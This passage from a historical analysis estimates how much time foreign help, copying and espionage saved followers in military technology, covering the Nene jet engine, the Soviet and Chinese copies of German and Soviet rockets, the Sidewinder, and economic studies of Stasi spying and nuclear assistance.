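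Neither man explained how anyone had measured the lead. Officials may have worked it out from public dates. Britain's first jet flew in May 1941, and the first Soviet fighters with copied German jet engines flew in April 1946, almost exactly five years later. Britain put the Nene on sale in 1946, and the Soviet Union was mass-producing it in 1949, three years later. If officials subtracted the second gap from the first, the result means little, because the first is between first flights and the second is between sale and mass production.

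The CIA's *Relative Technological Achievements in Weapon Characteristics in USSR and USA* plotted each country's best performance over time and measured how much later the Soviet line reached the same level. For aircraft speed, it found a Soviet lag of half a year in 1938 and 1.1 years in 1944. Engine thrust can be compared in a similar way. In June 1948 the German specialists on the Volga were testing a version of the Jumo 012 with practically the same thrust as the Nene, which had first run three years and eight months earlier. The Jumo was not a copy of anything Rolls-Royce had sold, so in thrust alone the sale may have saved the Soviet Union very little time.

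Even if both of Low's figures are right and the lead fell from five years to three, the sale saved the Soviet Union two years only if the lead would otherwise have stayed at five. It saved one year if Soviet and German engineers would have closed a year of the gap by themselves, and three if Britain would have pulled a year further ahead.

In November 1951 a Conservative minister reported that captured parts showed the MiG-15's engines were copies of the Nene, some with more thrust, and concluded that the Soviets had benefited substantially. According to Hansard for 21 November 1951, Labour members replied that intelligence officers had told one of them otherwise, and that Ministry of Supply experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the engines. Conservative ministers had an obvious reason to make the damage from the sale sound serious, and Labour members had reason to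 deny it. The captured parts disprove the Ministry experts' view, but they don't show what the Soviets would have built without the Nene.

### What the Soviets could have flown in Korea

The engine was probably the bottleneck for the MiG-15. Its designers had German research on swept wings, which the Soviets had found in Berlin, and according to Low they had an airframe ready for a fast engine. American designers used the same German research for the F-86 Sabre. A better engine could therefore make the whole aircraft ready sooner.

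The nearest substitute was the German specialists' engine, the 012B. In late 1948, one of its turbine blades broke in the 94th hour of its official 100-hour test. Sobolev and Khazanov write that the plant then gave it up because it was bulkier than the Nene copy and weighed one and a half times as much. A single-engine fighter would have had to carry an extra 360 to 400 kilograms, which would have somewhat slowed the fast climb that gave the MiG-15 much of its advantage.

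If engineers had fixed the blades in 1949 and factories had needed about a year to start mass production, as they did with the British engines, a heavier relative of the MiG-15 could have reached squadrons in late 1950 or 1951. That is one to two years later than the real MiG-15. A fully Soviet engine would have taken longer. One of Lyulka's later designs flamed out on a fighter's first flight in June 1951, and the engine that powered the supersonic MiG-19 finished its tests only in 1953. Soviet designers might have developed these engines faster without the Nene, so the dates may exaggerate the delay.

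The Soviets might also have got a Nene elsewhere, since Britain licensed the engine to firms in other countries, including Hispano-Suiza in France. Emanuel Shinwell, a minister at the time of the sale, argued in 1950 that Moscow would have found the information anyway. Low answered, correctly, that the information had come from the engines Britain sold, but this did not show that Moscow would have failed to get it without the sale.

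A two-year delay would have made a large difference in Korea. The MiG-15 appeared there about 13 months after it reached Soviet squadrons. A fighter that reached squadrons two years later would, after the same interval, have appeared in November 1952, eight months before the armistice. Until then, Soviet pilots might have flown the MiG-9. Its top speed of 910 km an hour was close to that of the American F-80, which was about 160 km an hour slower than the MiG-15. The MiG-9 could still have caught the propeller-driven B-29 bomber, but it would have had more trouble getting past the escorts and been no match for the Sabre. In October 1951 MiG-15s shot down six of nine B-29s on one mission, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*, and from the next month the Americans sent B-29s out only at night.

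Wigg suggested that the sale might have helped Britain by drawing Soviet effort away from German engines. The Nene was a *centrifugal* engine, which compresses air by flinging it outwards from a spinning wheel. The German engines were *axial*, compressing air as they drove it straight back through rows of blades. Axial engines are slimmer but harder to design, and British companies were already switching to them in the early 1950s. Low said he had found no justification for Wigg's argument.

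Sobolev and Khazanov's account partly supports Wigg, because the Nene ended work on the axial 012B as a fighter engine. But the German team used the same design as the basis for a *turboprop*, a turbine that drives a propeller. A more powerful engine from the same team later went into the Tu-95 bomber. Its turbine blades were made of a Nimonic alloy, which let it run hotter. In May 1954 Western observers in Moscow saw new bombers with axial jet engines that seemed more powerful than Britain's best. Any diversion was therefore short, and learning to make alloys like Nimonic 80 probably helped the Soviets build engines that had little else in common with the Nene.

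### A licensed engine and a copied bomber

The American company Pratt & Whitney also made the Nene, but under licence. It was entitled to the drawings and manufacturing data that Britain had refused the Soviets, and could ask Rolls-Royce for advice. Its version, the J42, powered the Grumman Panther, a US Navy fighter. Placha Hetman dates licensed production to 1947, while Sobolev and Khazanov date Soviet production of the Nene copy to 1948. Full cooperation may therefore have saved up to a year, though the earlier date could refer to the start of work on the engine rather than the first deliveries. Better-equipped American factories would probably have been quicker anyway. More clearly, the licence meant Pratt & Whitney did not have to find its own substitute for Nimonic 80.

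The Soviet Union copied the B-29 without any help from its maker. Three of these bombers made emergency landings in Siberia in 1944, and the Soviets kept them. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took the aircraft apart and reproduced them in about three years as the Tu-4, including the ashtrays. Tupolev's engineers could see from an intact aircraft how the parts fit together, but Soviet factories still had to learn to make every part.

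Ilya Grinberg, a historian of Russian aviation, told Smithsonian magazine that the Tu-4 project raised the standard of all Soviet industry and brought more precise manufacturing to the MiG programme. But he also says that some MiG-15s flew badly because their wings did not quite match. Nobody seems to have measured how much the Tu-4 project contributed, and Soviet factories were also learning from German and British engines at the same time.

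By contrast, the Soviet Union had put its leading bomber designer and a large part of its industry to work on copying the B-29, a propeller bomber that had first flown in 1942. Soviet propeller bombers could reach most major American targets only from Arctic airfields, on one-way flights. The MiG-15's success against the B-29 also suggested that the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, would be vulnerable to American jets.

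But the copy did not delay Tupolev for long. In 1951 engineers tested the German team's turboprop by mounting two on a Tu-4, and Tupolev's much larger Tu-95 first flew in November 1952. The Soviet Union might have had a modern bomber a little sooner if Tupolev had skipped the copy, but only if its factories could have learned to build one without first practicing on the copy.

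## German rockets in the Soviet Union and Soviet rockets in China

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had whole aircraft to take apart, but those copying the V-2, Germany's long-range rocket, reached its factory after the Americans had taken the best of its contents. They still flew a Soviet-made copy in October 1948, six years after the first successful German launch. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile, and two months later it agreed to give China an improved descendant of the V-2, with drawings and people to explain them.

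### What the victors took from Germany

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Its engine burned alcohol and liquid oxygen for about a minute, and the rocket then coasted to a target up to 300 kilometres away. The engine produced about 27 tons of thrust, while the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in use at the end of the war produced 1.5 tons. Georgy Tyulin, one of the first Soviet officers to inspect the German sites, blamed this gap on Stalin's arrests of the 1930s. The police had sent Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet missiles, to a labour camp in 1938.

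All the Allies wanted the German experts for their knowledge, not to punish them, Mick writes in *Serving Two Dictators*. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's technical head, chose to surrender to the Americans. The US Army got about 525 members of the rocket team, thirteen years of documents, and parts for at least 100 missiles, according to *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme. Soviet troops took over the underground factory in the summer of 1945 and found it mostly abandoned, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

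The Soviet search teams nevertheless found a lot. One depot held more than fifty new combustion chambers that had already been tested. Vasily Mishin, an engineer who became Korolev's deputy, tracked down a set of missile drawings in Czechoslovakia. The Soviets also hired about 200 German technicians. They later persuaded Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to the head of the German guidance laboratory, to move over from the American zone with his family.

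These Germans provided two kinds of help that the Soviets could not get from captured hardware. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, they wrote down how the programme had worked, including manufacturing directions and the tests a part had to pass. They also knew which firms had made the missing parts, and got some of those parts out of the western zones by trading food, tobacco and alcohol.

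Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops began putting German specialists from many industries on trains to the Soviet Union. The specialists included 152 rocket experts, who with their families numbered 495 people. Most of the experts ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow.

### From rebuilt V-2s to an intercontinental missile

Soviet crews fired their first rebuilt V-2 on 18 October 1947, eighteen months after the Americans first launched one. It flew 207 kilometres and landed 30 kilometres to the left of its target. The second went badly off course, and two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, helped find the fault in the guidance system. By 13 November the crews had launched eleven, five of which had reached their targets.

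There were too few German parts to build many more V-2s, so Stalin's government wanted a copy, the R-1, made entirely in Soviet factories. RussianSpaceWeb describes its design as mostly a repeat of the German one. The materials were the difficult part. The V-2 contained 86 kinds of steel, and in 1947 Soviet industry could match only 32 of them. It was also short of the right rubber, seals and insulation. According to Fourmilab's review of the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a guidance engineer, he and his colleagues found that copying could be harder than starting afresh. A copyist has to find a substitute for each foreign material and then check that the part still works, while the designer of a new rocket can choose materials that local factories already make.

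Korolev had warned the government of this in 1947. His engineers needed large sheets of special alloys, new relays and sensors, new ways of welding, and equipment for moving liquid oxygen. Thirty-five research institutes and eighteen factories took part.

The R-1 first flew successfully on 10 October 1948, 29 months after Stalin's order of May 1946. Nine of the twelve missiles launched that autumn covered roughly the full range, but only one landed inside the target area, which measured 16 by 8 kilometres. A year later, 17 of 20 landed inside it by one count, though another source gives nine. Turning the copy into a weapon the army would accept took another 25 months, until November 1950.

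| Missile | First launch | Range | What it owed to the V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt V-2 | October 1947 | About 300 km | Nearly everything, including most parts |
| R-1 | September 1948 | 270 km | The design, with Soviet materials |
| R-2 | October 1950 | 600 km | The basic layout and a strengthened engine |
| R-5 | March 1953 | 1,200 km | The fuel and an engine of the same family |
| R-7 | May 1957 | 8,000 km | Little that engineers could have copied directly |

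Korolev thought the R-1 was a waste of time and wanted to go straight to the R-2, which flew twice as far but weighed only about 500 kilograms more when empty. The R-2's warhead separated before re-entry, so the rest of the rocket no longer had to survive the heat. The wall of the alcohol tank also served as the outer skin, which saved the weight of a second shell. All twelve R-2s launched in late 1950 failed to meet their main objectives, but the missile entered service a year later.

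Korolev's engineers designed the R-7 to burn kerosene instead of alcohol and strapped several rockets side by side. They had looked at a German plan for an intercontinental missile that stacked one rocket on top of another, but preferred the side-by-side arrangement, which the Soviet engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov had been studying since 1947. An R-7 first flew an intercontinental distance on 21 August 1957.

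The V-2 probably saved Soviet engineers less than about three and a half years in building their first missile of this kind. The Germans began planning it in 1936 and needed about six years to fly it successfully. If Soviet engineers had started in May 1946 and taken equally long, they would have had such a missile in 1952, about three and a half years later than they did. They would probably have been faster, because the bombardment of London had shown everyone that such a rocket worked. The saving by 1957 is harder to estimate. The R-7 used little German hardware, but the people and factories that produced it had gained their experience on the V-2.

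The Soviet Union lost time on one German idea. In 1945 its engineers found a wartime study by Eugen Sänger and Irene Bredt of a piloted rocket plane that would skip along the top of the atmosphere and bomb New York. The first Soviet reviewers thought it was at least ten years away, and the Germans on Gorodomlya found serious errors in the study, but Stalin was taken with the idea. An institute under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh worked on it until 1950, then turned to a simpler unmanned cruise missile. Like Teller's early hydrogen bomb, the rocket plane was a design its inventors had never made work. The institute did learn a good deal about high-speed engines from the project.

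### The dispute over the deported Germans

How much the Germans contributed is hard to settle, partly because leading Soviet designers did not want their help. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, German engineers recalled that Korolev used them as little as he could even before the deportation. Early in 1947, twenty German engine specialists went to work with Valentin Glushko, who was in charge of missile engines, but he had little interest in their skills and they soon had to leave.

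The same book nevertheless calls the Germans indispensable to mastering the construction, production and testing of the V-2. Their help with the guidance fault of October 1947 is a good example. By May 1948 nearly all of them had been moved to the island, and nobody invited them to the R-1 launches that autumn.

The dispute is about the years in between. In 1947 Gröttrup's group proposed its own successor to the V-2, the G-1. Like the R-2, it had a 600-kilometre range and a separating warhead. Its design was bolder in some ways, because both its fuel tanks doubled as outer skin and much of its guidance equipment stayed on the ground. Dmitry Ustinov, the armaments minister, was inclined to let the Germans try. Mishin objected that the G-1 would need new factories and test sites, while the R-2 could use existing ones. In December 1948 the institute's council declined to build the G-1.

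It is hard to say who had which idea first. Mishin and a colleague had begun sketching the R-2 in early 1946. That summer the Soviets asked the Germans for improvements to the V-2, received about 150 and accepted half of them. Chertok later admitted that Korolev opposed the G-1 more for personal than for technical reasons. His admission carries some weight because he was Korolev's friend.

According to Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*, the Germans had all gone home by 1953. Some later gave their own accounts, including the aerodynamics specialist Werner Albring, who wrote a memoir. Such accounts are good evidence of what the Germans proposed but poor evidence of what the Soviets did with those proposals. The Germans might assume that the Soviets had built their designs, or not realize that their work had been used. After the first R-2 failed, for example, Soviet engineers built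 an electronic simulator of its steering that drew directly on Hoch's work, but Hoch did not know that the R-2 had flown.

The German specialists probably saved the Soviet programme many months up to the end of 1947 and much less time afterwards. Their rival design may have lost some of that time, since *Challenge to Apollo* finds that it drew people and money away from the R-2. They were most useful while Soviet engineers were trying to repeat what the Germans had already done, and their usefulness declined once Korolev had a team that could design its own rockets and wanted to.

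### Why von Braun's team did not put America ahead

The Soviet Union flew the first long-range missiles even though the United States had the best German rocket engineers, so access to the best people did not decide the race. The US Army launched 25 V-2s in 1946, before the Soviet Union had launched any, but then gave von Braun's team little to build for several years. The team's first large American missile, the Redstone, flew in August 1953, after the Soviet R-5. It carried a heavy warhead about 300 kilometres, no further than the V-2. The Air Force cancelled its intercontinental missile project in 1947 and made one an urgent priority only in the mid-1950s. That missile, the Atlas, flew its full range in November 1958, fifteen months after the R-7.

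Mishin gave the simplest explanation. The United States didn't really need an intercontinental missile, because it had the atomic bomb and its bombers could already reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe. Soviet bombers could not easily reach America and return. A participant in a 1947 Kremlin meeting recalled being told that funds for a transatlantic missile would be unlimited.

The American programme also had reason to wait, because its engineers expected lighter nuclear warheads that would need a smaller rocket, while Korolev had to lift a heavy warhead. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the Soviet advantage came from money and how much from the choice of design, but it does show that the American head start in people, papers and missiles, worth eighteen months in 1947, disappeared within a few years because Washington was in no hurry to use it.

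### China's copy of the R-2

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China with missiles and nuclear weapons. It sent sample R-2 missiles and then their drawings, along with engineers to help Chinese factories use the drawings. China had started its missile institute only a year earlier. Its head, Qian Xuesen, had been a leading rocket scientist in the United States until he was suspected of being a communist and left in 1955. Few of his staff had ever seen a missile.

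The Chinese called their copy "1059" because they hoped to finish it in October 1959, but they were about a year late. By then the two governments had quarrelled, and in July 1960 Moscow announced it was withdrawing all its specialists from China. The advisers at the missile institute left in August. In September a Chinese crew fired a Soviet-made R-2 with Chinese propellant, and on 5 November they successfully launched the copy.

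China took 37 months to go from the agreement to this flight. The Soviet Union, with far more industry and with German help, had taken 53 months from Stalin's order to the first launch of the R-2. If China would have needed at least that long on its own, Soviet help saved it at least 16 months. The true figure is probably much higher, given how little China had to start with.

The next missile, the DF-2, was meant to fly about twice as far, and Chinese engineers had to design it without Soviet advisers. They scaled up the design of the R-2. The first DF-2 crashed about a minute after launch on 21 March 1962. Investigators found that the designers had treated the missile as a rigid body, but its longer frame bent in flight and disrupted the controls. Parts of the engine were also too weak for its increased thrust. The engineers spent the next two years building test stands and testing first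 the parts and then the whole missile on the ground. A redesigned DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964.

The drawings of the R-2 gave the dimensions of every part, but not the reasons for them or which calculations would have to change in a longer missile. An experienced adviser might have warned the Chinese about bending. If so, losing the advisers delayed them by up to 27 months, the time between the failure and the success. The delay may have been much shorter, since even Korolev's experienced engineers lost missile after missile in 1950.

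The case doesn't neatly separate the value of the advisers from that of the documents, because drawings and advisers arrived together and the supply of both stopped at about the same time. The copy flew less than three months after the advisers left, but they had been there for most of the work. The dates do suggest that help with copying a missile was only partly useful for designing one.

China's lag behind the Soviet Union also grew by only about a year. China's copy of the R-2 flew ten years after the original, and the DF-2 flew a little over eleven years after the R-5, which had a similar range. Some of that increase must be due to the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward rather than to the absence of Soviet advisers.

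### The bomb model that never came

Under the same agreement, Moscow had promised China a model of an atomic bomb and technical data. In June 1959 it told China in a letter that it would not send them. China tested its own bomb on 16 October 1964.

The model would probably not have brought the test forward by much. China's uranium enrichment plant, which Soviet engineers had helped design and equip, first produced weapons-grade material in January 1964, nine months before the test. Uranium was therefore the bottleneck for most of the programme, as plutonium had been in the Soviet Union and Britain. The model could have saved at most nine months, unless it had freed scientists to work on the uranium. Losing the engineers who understood the enrichment plant probably hurt the programme more than not having the model.

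### A Sidewinder from the Taiwan Strait

China, in turn, passed a much smaller missile to the Soviet Union. In September 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired American Sidewinders at Chinese MiGs over the Taiwan Strait, the first use of guided air-to-air missiles in combat. According to the usual account, one lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later complained that the Chinese took months to hand it over.

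The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by 1961, two to three years after the Taiwanese attack and about five years after the Sidewinder had entered American service. American engineers had worked on the original for roughly a decade. Some Western accounts say that Stig Wennerström, a Swedish officer who spied for Moscow, supplied plans of the missile, but Soviet accounts do not mention him. If he did, the Soviets learned from plans as well as from a specimen.

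The Sidewinder suited copying unusually well. It was 13 centimetres across and light enough for a few men to carry, with about as much electronics as a household radio. A detector in the nose sensed the heat of an aircraft's engine, and the missile steered towards it without help from the pilot or a radar. Its cleverest features were also visible to anyone who took it apart. Rolling quickly in flight would have made the missile hard to guide, so its designers put a small notched wheel at the tip of each tail fin. The passing air spun the wheels, which acted as gyroscopes and moved small flaps to slow the roll. An engineer who saw the wheel could understand the idea and make one on an ordinary lathe.

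Materials were also less of an obstacle. Soviet factories already made solid-fuel rockets and simple electronics, so they had far less to invent than for the V-2 or the Nene's turbine blades. The air force could hang the K-13 under fighters it already flew, whereas the R-1 had needed a new brigade and a supply of liquid oxygen wherever it went.

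## Statistical studies and surveys of espionage, assistance and imitation

Historians know about the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder partly because it worked. They write less about stolen drawings that nobody used or foreign machines that nobody could run, so famous cases probably make outside help look more useful than it usually is. A statistical study can include these failures and compare many followers that got help with similar ones that got none. That comparison is as close as anyone has come to observing how a follower would have done alone.

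Most of these studies do not measure time, though. They measure costs, productivity, exports or the chance that a state gets a bomb.

### How long imitation takes in American industry

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared the time and money that innovators needed to bring 48 new products to market with what imitators needed for their own versions. The figures came from American firms, and the products included chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation took about 70 percent as long and cost about 65 percent as much.

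Imitation times varied widely. In about half of the cases, the imitator took either less than 40 percent as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, usually because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents delayed imitators less than one might expect, and rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

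One can work out a similar ratio, very roughly, for some of the military copies.

| Copy | Follower's time | Original developer's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet K-13, from the Sidewinder | 2–3 years | About 10 years | 0.2–0.3 |
| Soviet R-1, from the V-2 | 29 months | About 6 years | 0.4 |
| Chinese "1059", from the R-2 | 37 months | 53 months | 0.7 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 48 months from August 1945 | 45 months from October 1941 | 1.1 |

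These ratios vary about as widely as those for American products. The small missile was quick to copy, but the bomb took as long as the original because the Soviet Union had to build the same kind of factories. The last ratio depends heavily on the starting date, and counting from Stalin's first order in September 1942 raises it to 1.8.

None of these ratios measures the time saved, because they compare the follower with the leader and not with the same follower working alone.

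### What East German spies did for East German industry

The most thorough study of industrial spying covers East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had informants throughout West German industry. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched the informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 with the total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital) of East and West German industries. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

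The Stasi's electronic index of reports survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson count 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. The most productive informant, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344 items, while the median informant sent four. Stasi staff had given each item keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign most items to one or more of 16 industries. About two-thirds of the assigned items concerned computers and electronics.

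East German companies could ask the Stasi to steal the technology they wanted, but even this very capable spy service took 18 to 21 months to fill one such order. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered information on making such circuits in May 1988 and the technology for the chip itself that September.

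To estimate the effect of the reports, Glitz and Meyersson used an equation of this form:

change in productivity gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (reports in the last three years ÷ East German output) + other influences

The other influences include the size of the initial gap and the difference in patent applications, a proxy for each side's own research. The equation also allows for lasting differences between industries and for events that affect all industries at once. In effect, it tests whether an industry caught up faster than usual after the Stasi had sent it more reports than usual.

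The published estimate of *ρ* is −0.052, according to the appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's article. A one-standard-deviation increase in spying, or 1.4 more reports per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over the following three years.

The Stasi may have sent its spies where East Germany already expected to catch up, or where it feared falling behind, so Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of reports that were unrelated to current priorities. One method used only the flow expected from informants already in place in 1970. The other used cases where productive informants stopped reporting, in many cases probably because they had retired or changed jobs.

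Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, but neither estimate is precise. On a conservative test designed for a small number of industries, results this strong would appear about 15 percent of the time even if spying had no effect. The effect is also smaller and less certain when measured over five years.

Other checks support the main finding. The reports had no clear effect on West German productivity, or on the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries that did not receive them from the Stasi. Spying probably helped East German industry, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The 2017 version implied that the productivity ratio would have been only about 6 percent lower without spying, less than half the published figure.

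### Few useful reports, and less research at home

The Stasi began grading its reports in 1980, and only 2.8 percent of those graded received the top mark, "very valuable". In the 2017 analysis, one of these was worth about 70 times as much as the average report. Reports with the second-highest mark had no clear effect, while those with a low mark seemed to help somewhat. Either the grades were a poor guide except at the top, or some of these results are due to chance. In either case, the number of stolen documents is a poor measure of how much a follower gained.

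The reports helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of observations with the smallest productivity gap, each report had about twelve times the effect it had in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity. Another possible explanation is that the first few reports an industry receives are more useful than later ones. The four industries with the smallest average gaps (energy and water, petroleum, mining and food) also received the fewest reports for their size.

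Spying also seems to have displaced research. The same increase of 1.4 reports per million euros of output reduced later East German patent applications by about half of their average level. Patent counts may exaggerate the loss of research, since a company that copies a Western product has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard on the copy. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, drawing on the Stasi's files, also argued that the country put ever more money into stealing technology instead of developing it, and that the secrecy that spying required was bad for science.

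Electronics shows how both findings can be true. It received far more reports than any other industry, but its productivity gap with West Germany still grew, from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. The 2017 paper estimates that the gap would have reached 562 percent without spying. Meyersson described espionage as a way to keep up and said, in remarks that OODA Loop reposted, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader."

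### What the victim loses

A follower's gain can be much smaller than the leader's loss. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known cases of spying on American companies, 80 percent of them for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused it.

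American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports in those industries did not increase on net. The fall seems too large for a few thefts to explain, and some of these industries may have been declining for other reasons. But if the effect on research spending is real, theft can shorten a follower's lag even when the follower learns little, because the leader slows down.

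People sometimes confuse the thief's gains with the victim's losses. According to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a 2018 report that put the European Union's losses from cybertheft at up to €60 billion relied heavily on the East German study. That study measured the thief's gains and found no clear effect on the victim's productivity.

### Steel plants with and without Soviet teachers

The value of equipment is easier to separate from the value of teachers in China's steel industry than in its missile programme. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of whole Soviet factories, including 304 steel plants. Each plant was supposed to get modern Soviet equipment, and then Soviet experts who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years.

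Many deliveries were late. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960, 98 of the plants had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and were using old Chinese machinery. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) used internal industry reports to follow all three groups from 1949 to 2000.

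The comparison is fair only if the causes of the delays had nothing to do with how good the plants were. Some look accidental. For example, plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy one blast furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts set out late because their translators had trouble learning Chinese, and they had trained only the workers at Baotou when Moscow called them home. Giorcelli and Li also found that the three groups of plants were alike at the start and had been developing in the same way before the Soviet help arrived.

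For about six years, plants that got only equipment did better than those that got nothing. Then their advantage shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also got training produced around 20 percent more than the equipment-only plants within 20 years, and roughly 50 percent more after 40. Their productivity rose by similar amounts.

The trained plants kept their lead because they could replace what the Soviets had given them. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China was almost cut off from foreign technology, only these plants developed new steelmaking processes, adopted modern machinery and made more high-quality steel. But at Tangshan, which had the equipment but no training, an American visitor in the early 1960s found workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping enormous amounts of steel.

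Managers in a planned economy had reason to exaggerate in their factory reports, but this would bias the comparison only if trained plants exaggerated more than the others. Separate records of new technology also show the same pattern. The study is therefore the best evidence that teaching has lasting benefits beyond those of equipment alone. It is weaker evidence that teaching speeds up early results, and a government that wants one working weapon within five years might do nearly as well with equipment and no teachers.

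### Why studies of nuclear assistance disagree

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that *sensitive nuclear assistance* made states more likely to get nuclear weapons, as did a higher level of industry. He uses the term for state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities to make it, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*.

Nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and Kroenig counts three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, as having received such assistance. France gave Israel a reactor, a plutonium plant and a weapon design, and let Israelis watch French tests. China gave Pakistan a design and enriched uranium, and its technicians stayed until Pakistan's enrichment plant was fully working.

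The assisted states did not build weapons especially quickly. By Kroenig's dates, Israel and Pakistan each assembled a first weapon nine years after the help began, and China tested one after six. Britain, which he counts as unassisted, took just under seven years from approving a plutonium reactor to its first test. Britain had far more industry and experience than the other three, so the dates do not show that help was useless, but they suggest that it mattered more for whether a state built a weapon than for how fast.

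The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more doubtful. According to Kroenig, Montgomery argued in 2005 that states receiving nuclear assistance would still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In a later book chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, he argued that assistance can even slow a programme down. This could happen if a government that can buy a plant neglects to train the engineers needed to run it.

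Libya fits Montgomery's argument, because it bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan but gave up its programme without ever having a bomb. Kroenig mentions North Korea, another of Khan's customers, which tested a bomb in 2006. But that bomb used plutonium from North Korea's own reactor, and Khan had sold technology for enriching uranium, so his help cannot have contributed much to it.

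In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp gives a different reason to doubt that help saves much time. His evidence is the history of the *gas centrifuge*, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. Kroenig uses the centrifuge as an example of a machine that inexperienced engineers struggle to control. Kemp found that small teams in several countries had built simple working centrifuges with little foreign help, often within a year or two. If so, help with the basic machine can save a capable state only a year or two. Help with a whole plant could save more, because a bomb programme needs thousands of centrifuges running together. Many of the teams Kemp studied also had access to an unclassified 1960 report by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union.

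These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Kroenig compares assisted states with all the others, most of which never seriously tried to build a bomb. Montgomery examines how well programmes went in the states that did try. Kemp studies one machine, and many of the teams that built it worked in industrial countries.

Kroenig's definition of assistance also leaves out a lot of help. It covers only help that a supplier gives deliberately, so the Soviet Union counts as unassisted despite Fuchs's spying. Britain and India also count as unassisted, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and India made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor from Canada. If these three counted as assisted, at least six of the nine nuclear states would have had important foreign help. The link between help and success might then look stronger, but it could also look weaker,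 because so many other states received reactors without building a bomb.

Selection is harder to deal with. Kroenig found in other research that suppliers prefer to help states that share an enemy with them. A state with a dangerous enemy is likely to work hard for a bomb anyway, so some of the apparent effect of assistance may come from the state's own determination. Kroenig allows for several such motives, but nobody can measure determination well. Comparisons among states that were all trying to build a bomb have the opposite problem. Struggling states have the most reason to seek help, so the help looks useless or harmful even if they would have done worse without it.

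### The Soviet Union's own figures

The Soviet government recorded what it gained from Western technology. A KGB officer passed some of these records to France in the early 1980s, and the CIA drew on such material for *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to this paper, each year the commission in charge of Soviet arms production approved more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents, collectors fulfilled about a third of them, and thousands of military research projects benefited.

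The paper also contains one of the few official estimates of time saved. Soviet officials believed that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million roubles.

Almost everyone who handled these figures had a reason to prefer large ones, though that doesn't make the figures false. Ministries could cite big savings to justify their next requests, and the spy services could cite them to justify their budgets. The CIA and the Defense Department published the paper while the Reagan administration was pressing for tighter export controls. The Stasi's officials had similar incentives, and they valued the benefits of their spying at about 1.5 billion East German marks a year in the late 1980s. The 2017 study's estimate was much higher, at about 7.3 billion West German marks for 1988.

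The five-year figure is also a guess about how quickly Soviet engineers would have progressed without the documents, and it applies only to the radar. A new fighter would have arrived five years sooner only if the radar was what was holding it up.

### From factories to weapons, and from productivity to months

The East German study supports the claim that spying helped, but its result cannot be converted into a usable number of months. West German productivity grew by about 0.8 percent a year on average across the 16 industries, so a 13.3 percent difference equals about 17 years of West German growth. But the same calculation puts East Germany more than 120 years behind in 1989, and its factories were not using the technology of the 1860s. Productivity also depends on management, supplies and incentives, which stolen documents could not fix.

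An imitator's cost savings are not a good guide to its time savings either. The average imitator in Mansfield's sample saved about a third of both, but companies normally try to keep costs down, while a government in an arms race will often pay more to finish sooner, as Stalin's did to an extreme degree with its bomb programme.

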